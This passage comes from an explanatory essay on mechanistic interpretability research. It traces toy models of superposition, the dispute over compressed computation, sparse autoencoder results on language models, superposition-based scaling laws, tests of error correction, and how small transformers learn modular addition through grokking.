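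Elhage and colleagues warned that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a peculiarity of their toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a good explanation for the shapes within the toy model. It reports that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity and, taking that as an assumption, proves that the features must form tight frames, which are sets of directions that cover their part of the space evenly, as the pentagon does. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the shapes change with the set-up. A quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms small polytopes, and correlated data can produce clusters and cycles. Finding pentagons in the toy model is therefore little reason to expect them in a language model.

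The geometry does matter for the idea that researchers take up toy models that surprise them. Grokking was discovered by accident, but Elhage and colleagues already suspected superposition and built a network to demonstrate it, much as the makers of gridworlds set out to demonstrate known problems. They had not foreseen the geometric structure they found inside the network, though. Replying to two OpenAI researchers who had replicated the results, they wrote that some findings "were quite surprising to us", and McGrath remarked on how much such a simple setting could produce. Both comments date from around the time of publication, so hindsight is unlikely to have influenced them.

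### Computing with shared neurons

The experiments so far only store features and read them back. To see whether a network can also compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input. The inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, the hidden layer had ReLU neurons, and the network had separate weights for reading and writing:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

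Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network can compute the absolute value of one feature with two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. Given three features and six neurons, gradient descent found this solution. The experimenters then used 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each, and made each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. When features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, each neuron was used for a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were used for more than one, and at 0.1 per cent, every neuron was used for many.

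"Toy Models of Superposition" explains how two features share a neuron in one network with only a little superposition. The neuron has input weights of about 2 and −1/2 for the two features, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature equals 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. If the second feature equals −1, the activation is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only 1/4 to the first. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on the second output. When the first feature would disturb that output, another neuron makes it negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

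Elhage and colleagues could not say how much extra computation superposition made possible, because changing the sparsity changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable. They also left open whether the absolute value was a typical computation or a special case.

### What the toy was supposed to show about large networks

The paper's firmest claim is that superposition occurs in at least some neural networks produced by ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about larger networks, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They thought superposition itself, and the mixture of polysemantic and single-meaning neurons, would probably carry over. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps during training, when features moved from one arrangement to another.

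The evidence from real networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" consisted of observations that fit the toy model. Polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they are more common in later layers, which detect more complex and presumably rarer things. This fits the toy model, in which rarer features lead to more superposition. Neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases, such as whether "die" is an English, German or Dutch word. These observations were already known, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

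Two larger ideas remained conjectures. One was that a real network approximately simulates a much bigger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The other was that superposition helps explain adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The toy model's vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker can exploit the overlaps between features, but Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real image classifiers this explains. They also suggested searching trained networks for the hidden directions, which researchers later did with sparse autoencoders.

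Researchers could test the superposition model quickly. The paper came out in Anthropic's own online series rather than at a conference, but people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research had replicated parts of it from an early draft. The OpenAI researchers said this took "very little fuss". The replications are good evidence that the results are real, but weaker evidence that the field accepted the model, because the authors chose the commentators from people they had already discussed the work with.

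### The dispute over compressed computation

Later researchers were less satisfied with the absolute-value experiment than with the storage results. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the 2022 toy models focused on representation and that their computation was largely trivial. Adler and Shavit had already proved, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), that for a broad class of problems, computing k features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons. Doubling the number of neurons can therefore at best roughly quadruple the number of features a network computes. But this bound does not establish whether gradient descent ever finds a network that efficient.

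In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Braun and colleagues, seemed to provide an example of computation in superposition. It introduced a toy model with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse features, each between −1 and 1 when active. The target for each feature was x + ReLU(x). A connection around the neurons supplied x, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x). A network without superposition could compute this perfectly for 50 features and ignore the others. The squared error averages 1/6 for an ignored feature, so it would average 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it appeared to treat all the features alike.

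Bhagat and colleagues found another reason for the low error, which they reported that June in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). Braun and colleagues had represented the features as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions overlap slightly, so the connection that was supposed to supply x also mixed in small amounts of the other features. In effect the neurons had to learn

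y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the mixing. This looks like a harder task, but the network could lower its error by reproducing part of Mx, which does not require it to compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing M. When they removed it, the trained network did no better than the simple solution of ignoring half the features. When they increased it from zero, the error fell almost in proportion. To test whether the mixing only helped gradient descent find a better solution that would also work without it, they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it. The error immediately rose to at least that of the simple solution.

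The episode shows how gradient-trained toy models differ from hand-specified agents. A critic of a hand-specified agent can dispute its definition or a proof about it. Here, the researchers who built the toy model had misread what their own network was doing, and others were able to show the mistake by experiment within months.

A year later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, fixed the toy model. They removed the connection that caused the mixing, but with the usual squared error the network still learned only half the features. They then replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, known as L⁴ loss. Under squared error, an error of 1 on a single feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 on a hundred features. Under L⁴ loss, the hundred small errors add only a hundredth as much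 as the large one, so the network gets a lower loss by computing every function roughly than by computing half of them perfectly.

The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its L⁴ loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Every other exponent above 2 that the experimenters tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. They worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which acts as its codeword, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve of these sets. When the experimenters moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature whose codeword had the same number of neurons, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. Given the codewords, three numbers were enough to describe a network whose loss was only 13 per cent higher than the trained one's. The experimenters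 could not fully explain the remaining gap, which comes from small variations in the weights.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same contrast between the two losses in 400 small networks of different widths. They measured the interference left after the best linear readout of the features and compared it with the theoretical minimum. It was 19 to 32 times the minimum after training with squared error, and almost exactly at the minimum after training with L⁴ loss. But they warn against taking the second result as a sign of clever design, because random directions come just as close. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found something similar for their codewords. Sets of neurons they chose themselves, with little overlap, did about as well as the sets the network had learned, once they had reduced both networks to three numbers.

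The dispute is weaker evidence about acceptance by outsiders, because Stefan Heimersheim was an author of the original toy model, its refutation and its repair. The link to large models also remains uncertain, because the choice between squared error and L⁴ loss decided whether this toy network computed in superposition at all, and developers usually train language models with neither.

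## Whether larger models confirmed the superposition model, and when

Experiments on small networks cannot settle whether language models use superposition. If researchers accepted the toy model because its predictions were confirmed, evidence from language models should have come before most of them adopted it. Elhage and colleagues published the toy model in September 2022, and the first systematic search for superposition in language models appeared in May 2023.

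### The first eight months

Other researchers began building on the toy model within weeks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reviews much of this early work. Scherlis and colleagues worked out mathematically when a network should give a feature its own neuron, and Jermyn and colleagues looked for ways to train small networks whose neurons each have a single meaning. In January 2023, the original group at Anthropic reported in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that toy networks trained on little data store individual training examples, rather than general features, in superposition. Marius Hobbhahn soon replicated some of those findings and extended them to other networks.

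All of this research was on toy models, and it came from a fairly small circle. Scherlis, for example, worked at Redwood Research, which had already replicated the original results from a draft. Bricken and colleagues, who belonged to the group that had built the toy model, recorded in their review who took it up but not how many people did.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture published an interim report on a method for extracting features from superposition. They tried it on a one-layer transformer language model and identified more features than the layer had dimensions. The work was preliminary, but it shows that outsiders were building tools on the assumption that superposition was real before anyone had tested that assumption thoroughly.

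### Searching for features with a few neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a property of the text from the activations of only a few neurons. If a single neuron is enough to distinguish Python code from other text, that neuron may be dedicated to Python. If a probe needs several neurons, and each also fires on unrelated things, the feature is probably spread across them.

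The experimenters probed for more than 100 features. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad properties such as the programming language. In the early layers, the models represented phrases such as "social security" with combinations of polysemantic neurons, each of which also fired on many unrelated phrases. This fits the toy model, in which common and important features get their own dimensions and rarer features share dimensions.

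The toy model also gave Gurnee and colleagues a more specific sign of superposition to look for: large input weights and negative biases, which reduce the effects of interference in the toy networks. The weights and biases of the Pythia models suggested much more superposition in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. This was modest evidence, because nobody knew the true features. A probe may need several neurons only because the experimenters' definition of a property differs slightly from the feature the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that any neuron had just one meaning.

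### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes can find only the features that someone thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Sharkey's group had tried, is a second network that learns a list of features from a model's activations. For activations x, it first computes a strength for each candidate feature,

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)ᵢ,

where the weights Wₑ and the biases b and c are parameters. It then reconstructs the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

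x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Training reduces the loss

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with few features. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

The penalty is necessary because, when there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations of directions can produce the same activations. Take the toy model's pentagon, with all five directions at length 1. A hidden vector of length 1 that points at one corner could come from that corner's feature at strength 1, or from its two neighbours, each at strength 1.62. The penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature, which is usually correct if features rarely occur together.

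Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. One of these features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched this feature, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

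The researchers also checked that the model used these features. When they removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they replaced all the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement that the layer normally makes to its predictions. As a control, they shuffled the language model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, so the text alone did not explain the richer features in the original model.

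A few weeks earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, had reported similar results from a separate project that built on Sharkey's. According to Bricken and colleagues, Sharkey's project was a response to the 2022 toy model. They also write that toy models with known features were crucial to their early progress, because they could check whether an autoencoder had found the right features only in those models.

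*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then tested the method on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper appeared online in May 2024 and as a preprint two years later. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Others responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code, and the researchers could change the model's output by raising or lowering these features' activations.

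### Why interpretable features do not test the toy model's numbers

These results support the idea that a layer represents many more features than it has neurons, as directions that are rarely all active at once. They provide little evidence about the rest of the toy model. The experimenters choose how many features an autoencoder has, so finding millions does not show how many the language model uses. An autoencoder also does not show whether features are arranged in pentagons, or at what sparsity a model starts to share dimensions.

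The geometry that Bricken and colleagues could compare differed from the toy model's. As they trained larger autoencoders, single features split into groups of similar ones. One feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that encode ordinary text. These three had similar directions, whereas features in the original toy model are usually spread apart. Bricken and colleagues concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than in the toy model, which leaves out features that occur together and have similar effects on the output.

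Experiments on language models also weakened one of the original arguments for superposition, which was that language models contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features. Such neurons can reduce a model's loss even without superposition. For example, a model might have one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. When Bricken and colleagues trained language models in ways that ruled out superposition, the models still had polysemantic neurons.

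In the one-layer model, a feature's effect on most possible next words looked like noise, and the noise differed between two models trained from different random starts. Olah, Turner and Conerly later reproduced this pattern in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), using a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where they could show that the noise came from interference. But they designed the toy model to match observations they already had, stopped its training early to improve the match, and asked readers to treat the results with low confidence.

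### A prediction about loss and width

In May 2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore) reported the first numerical test of the toy model against large language models. The paper used the toy model to explain the scaling law by which a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. Ziming Liu, who co-wrote the paper, is the physicist who recommends building intermediate cases between toys and real models.

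They kept the toy's network and its squared error, but made some features more common than others. In most experiments, the probability pᵢ that the i-th most common feature is active was proportional to 1/i^α. A large α means that a few features dominate. They also needed a way to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data, and they used weight decay. Strong weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features to almost nothing, so a network with m hidden dimensions keeps only about m features. For the opposite effect, they pulled every direction towards length 1:

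Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + ηg(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)Wᵢ,

where η is the learning rate and g sets the strength of the pull. Directions shorter than 1 grow and longer ones shrink, so the network represents every feature and the directions have to overlap.

With weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the features that the network drops. An active feature's squared strength averages 4/3 in this version, which gives

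L ≈ (4/3) Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ.

If α is greater than 1, this sum falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). The benefit of extra width therefore depends on the data. At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps instead. Take ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions. If we square the overlap of every direction with every direction, including itself, the squares add up to at least ν²/m, and they reach that minimum when the directions cover the space evenly. Subtracting the ν overlaps of directions with themselves, which all equal 1, and dividing by the ν(ν − 1) pairs that remain gives the smallest possible average squared overlap:

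(ν²/m − ν) / (ν(ν − 1)) = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)).

For the pentagon, which has ν = 5 features in m = 2 dimensions, the mean squared overlap between different features is 3/8. When ν is much larger than m, it is approximately 1/m. An active feature adds an error to every other feature's output in proportion to the overlap between the two, so the squared error also falls as 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss for a wide range of data.

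The rule has limits because only about m²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps this small. When α is above about 1.5, crowding among the rarest features starts to determine the loss, which then falls roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments and gave an informal argument for it, but did not solve the model.

Liu and colleagues applied the prediction to language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A language model stores a direction for every token and compares its final activations with all of them. Typically there are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All the tokens had directions with lengths well above zero, which they took as a sign of strong superposition.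 Token frequencies gave an α close to 1, so the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

A model that can output 50,000 different tokens needs a direction for each, and they cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. Some superposition among token directions is therefore unavoidable, and finding it is not evidence that more abstract features, such as deception, also share dimensions.

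The loss is a better test. Liu and colleagues measured it on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀,

with the same C and a for every model, and a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text. The constant is needed because even a perfect model cannot predict language exactly. They also used results from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how large to make language models. In that study the loss fell with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grew as width to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is 0.35 × 2.52 = 0.88.

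| Networks | Exponent a (the prediction is 1) |
|---|---|
| Toy model, feature frequencies falling exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Toy model, frequencies falling as a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy model, frequencies falling in a straight line | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Four families of open language models | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla models | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

The language models' exponents are close to 1 but about two standard errors below it. This may be because wider models usually also have more layers, so a formula that contains only width mixes the two effects. In slides for a conference that December, Liu and colleagues reported a fit with a separate term for depth and a width exponent of 0.98.

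### Other ways to get the same exponent

A loss that falls as 1/m does not prove that superposition causes the fall. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same objection. Several other causes are possible.

Random directions have the same overlaps as trained ones, a caveat included in the slides. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 in m dimensions add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. The overlap result therefore does not show that training arranged the directions well, which matches what Borobia and colleagues found in small networks.

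Averaging can also produce a 1/m law without superposition. If many neurons estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls in inverse proportion to their number. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies when there are more neurons than a task needs, whereas language models have too few dimensions for their features. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss in language models also falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because many layers make similar contributions and their errors average out. If so, loss can scale with nearly the same exponent in width and depth for two different reasons.

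Weak superposition could also produce an exponent of 1 if the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell as 1/i². Token frequencies fall more slowly than that, but nobody has measured the frequencies of a language model's more abstract features. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) notes that other theories trace scaling laws to the shape of the data or the loss function, then extends the superposition account from model width to training time.

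*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the Pythia and Chinchilla results with a formula that combines width, depth and training time. The fit is good, with the exponents fixed in advance at 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for time. This shows that these values are compatible with the data, but not how well other values would fit.

A stronger test would vary superposition in language models. The toy model predicts that strong weight decay would weaken superposition and make the exponent depend on the data. Diaz-Rodriguez asks for this kind of prediction, one that includes a condition under which the pattern should disappear. Liu and colleagues compared existing models, all of them apparently in strong superposition, so they could not test what happens when superposition is weak.

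### The record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which had supplied most of the evidence for superposition, had problems, some of them visible from the start. In the largest of the three that Templeton and colleagues trained, 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Each of the three explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

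The features also depend on the autoencoder. A larger one may split a feature that a smaller one keeps whole, and another training run may produce a different set. A general feature can also fail to respond in cases where a more specific one does, which researchers call absorption. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when their main Arabic feature failed to respond to "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", in exactly the places where another Arabic feature did. Using only the main feature to detect Arabic would have missed those cases.

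A more serious problem is that high scores on several common tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions a language model really uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These scored nearly as well on those tests as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues were testing whether an autoencoder's learned directions mattered, whereas Bricken and colleagues had scrambled the language model in their control to test whether its training mattered.

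Some features may not be single directions. Li and colleagues raised an early challenge when they could not find directions for black and white pieces in a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Neel Nanda then answered that challenge by finding directions for "my piece" and "the opponent's piece". But in 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and an autoencoder that looks for single directions can only break it into pieces. This contradicts the toy model's assumption that every feature is one number along one direction, but it doesn't contradict superposition, since circles can overlap as well as lines can.

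Google DeepMind had released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give work on them lower priority. In December the team, led by Nanda, announced a broader turn to "pragmatic interpretability". It would choose problems that matter for safety and judge any method by whether it helps on a measurable task, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks.

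This was a judgement about what is useful. A network could store its features exactly as the toy model describes and still be too complicated for an autoencoder to untangle. But the toy model was important to many interpretability researchers because they hoped to undo superposition and read off a complete list of features, and the judgement is a setback for that hope. Nanda, who changed course, had helped to find the early evidence as an author of the 2023 probing study.

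### Error correction in language models

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for superposition without relying on autoencoders. Theorists had argued that a network computing with overlapping features must keep removing interference, or errors would build up from layer to layer. Such a network should therefore respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of directions, which is more likely to be noise.

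The experimenters changed a language model's activations at an early layer and measured the effect near the end. Small changes had almost no effect, so they recorded how large a change had to be before the effect passed a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of the two. They found the gender direction by averaging the difference in activations between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

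They summarized the results with an exponent p. Suppose that a change of size 1 along either direction alone is just enough to reach the threshold. A change of size s₁ along one and s₂ along the other then reaches it when

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, not how it is divided between the two directions. If p is greater than 2, a mixture of the two has to be larger than a change along just one to have the same effect. The boundary at 2 matters because a network with p = 2 has at most as many independent sensitivities as dimensions, so it cannot single out the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

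Across 318 pairs of directions in the language model Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30. It was 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. These differences are the strictest control because they resemble real activations in everything but meaning. Values were also above 2 in five other language models. Gradually rotating the directions away from the supposed features reduced p to 2.

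The effect is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a change along one direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately inaccurate ones.

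They also point out that language models may have learned to resist small disturbances in general, or may pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones, without correcting errors feature by feature. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to maximize p did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p does not show that a direction is a feature. The result is still useful because it tests a consequence of computing in superposition that researchers had not used to develop the idea, though that consequence comes from later theory, not directly from the 2022 toy model.

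### The dates compared

Researchers outside Anthropic had extended the toy model and begun to build tools from it before Gurnee and colleagues published any systematic evidence from language models, so confirmation cannot explain why they adopted it. But these early adopters were few, and the evidence appeared only eight months after the toy model. Wider interest may have grown partly because the probes and autoencoders seemed to work.

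The toy model's first numerical prediction for language models was tested 32 months after publication. By then, Anthropic had trained autoencoders on a commercial model because it expected superposition there. As late as June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote that researchers commonly assume superposition in language models, although the evidence for it was only indirect and came chiefly from sparse autoencoders. Many researchers had therefore accepted the qualitative idea that language models use superposition well before anyone tested the toy model's quantitative predictions. The success of sparse autoencoders, which the toy model had inspired, probably persuaded more of them than the results of those tests.

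## Grokking: how a small transformer learns modular addition after memorizing

In the two years after OpenAI researchers reported grokking, researchers elsewhere worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. They disagreed about why it learns to add only long after memorizing its training examples. They tested their explanations almost entirely on small networks, and whether large language models also grok is a separate question.

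### Filling in the table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of binary operations, such as addition modulo 97. The addition table has a row and a column for each number from 0 to 96, and each of its 9,409 entries is the remainder when the sum of the row and column numbers is divided by 97. They trained each network on a random share of the entries and tested it on the rest. They represented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

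In their best-known run, a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters learned division modulo 97 from half the table. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The experimenters had turned off weight decay in this run to show how late generalization could come. In tests on another table, the network needed less than half as many examples with weight decay as with most other changes to the training.

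The delay between memorizing and generalizing depended heavily on the share of the table used for training. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of a table for combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. The time to memorize stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

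### Addition as rotation

When Power and colleagues plotted some of the trained weights for modular addition, the numbers formed a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle was for in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

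The network first turns each number into a list of 128 values, its embedding. After training, the embedding of a number a consists mostly of the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. For k = 1, the numbers sit around a circle in order, like the hours on a clock. For k = 2, each number is two places further around the circle than the one before it. The network uses several frequencies at once.

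It then has to add the angles of its two inputs. If w stands for 2πk/p, the cosine and sine of the total come from products:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

A transformer can compute such products because attention, which moves information between positions, multiplies that information by a weight that depends on the inputs. The layer of neurons after attention completes the calculation.

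Finally, the network compares the total with each possible answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so the output weights can store them. The score for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the network's frequencies k. When c is the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p and every cosine equals 1. For any other c, the cosines differ from one frequency to another and partly cancel.

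If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2. For k = 1, the two angles are about 257° and 206°. They add up to 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle of the number 2. The table shows the scores when the network uses k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
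| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the answers 1 and 3 would score 0.62, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them. With all three frequencies, the right answer leads by 3.5. The wrong answers tie because the example uses every distinct frequency available for p = 7. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of the 56 available for p = 113 (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A few are enough because an answer that scores well at one frequency can score badly at another. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

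A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then tested their explanation with ablations, which remove or replace part of a network's computation to see what changes. They used a Fourier transform to split the scores into waves of different frequencies. When they deleted every wave outside the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other waves had only been adding noise. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

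Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies. Deleting those frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11. That is worse than guessing with equal probability among all 113 answers, which gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.7.

### A second algorithm

This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but it does not cover every network that learns the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them, so that attention could not multiply one input by the other. The transformers with fixed attention weights also arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add, but by a different method.

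The method starts from the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all come to 6 o'clock. The midpoints of these three pairs all lie on the line from 3 to 9 through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza, and the one that adds angles the Clock. At one frequency, the Pizza gives an answer c the score

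|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the network is less confident when its inputs are far apart on the circle. The second is the Clock's score. In the p = 7 example, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 3 for both 1 + 1 and 5 + 4. The Pizza also gives it 3 for 1 + 1, but only 0.90 + 0.62 + 0.22 ≈ 1.75 for 5 + 4.

The experimenters could tell the algorithms apart by their scores. In a network with fixed attention, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. The Pizza fails when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Using several circles reduced this problem. The network answered 33 per cent of the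 pairs correctly with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from none to normal, and the learned algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not decode. Nanda and colleagues had found versions of the Clock in all their networks that generalized with weight decay, but they had tried fewer designs. So knowing the task and the training method isn't enough to predict which algorithm a small network will learn, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a large network's algorithm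 from a small one's.

### Three phases of training

The Fourier algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues look for progress during the long period when accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before accuracy appears to jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss after an experimenter deletes everything except the key frequencies from its scores. A low restricted loss means the Fourier algorithm already works by itself. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples after the experimenter deletes only the key frequencies. If it is low, the network can still answer those examples from memory.

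| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

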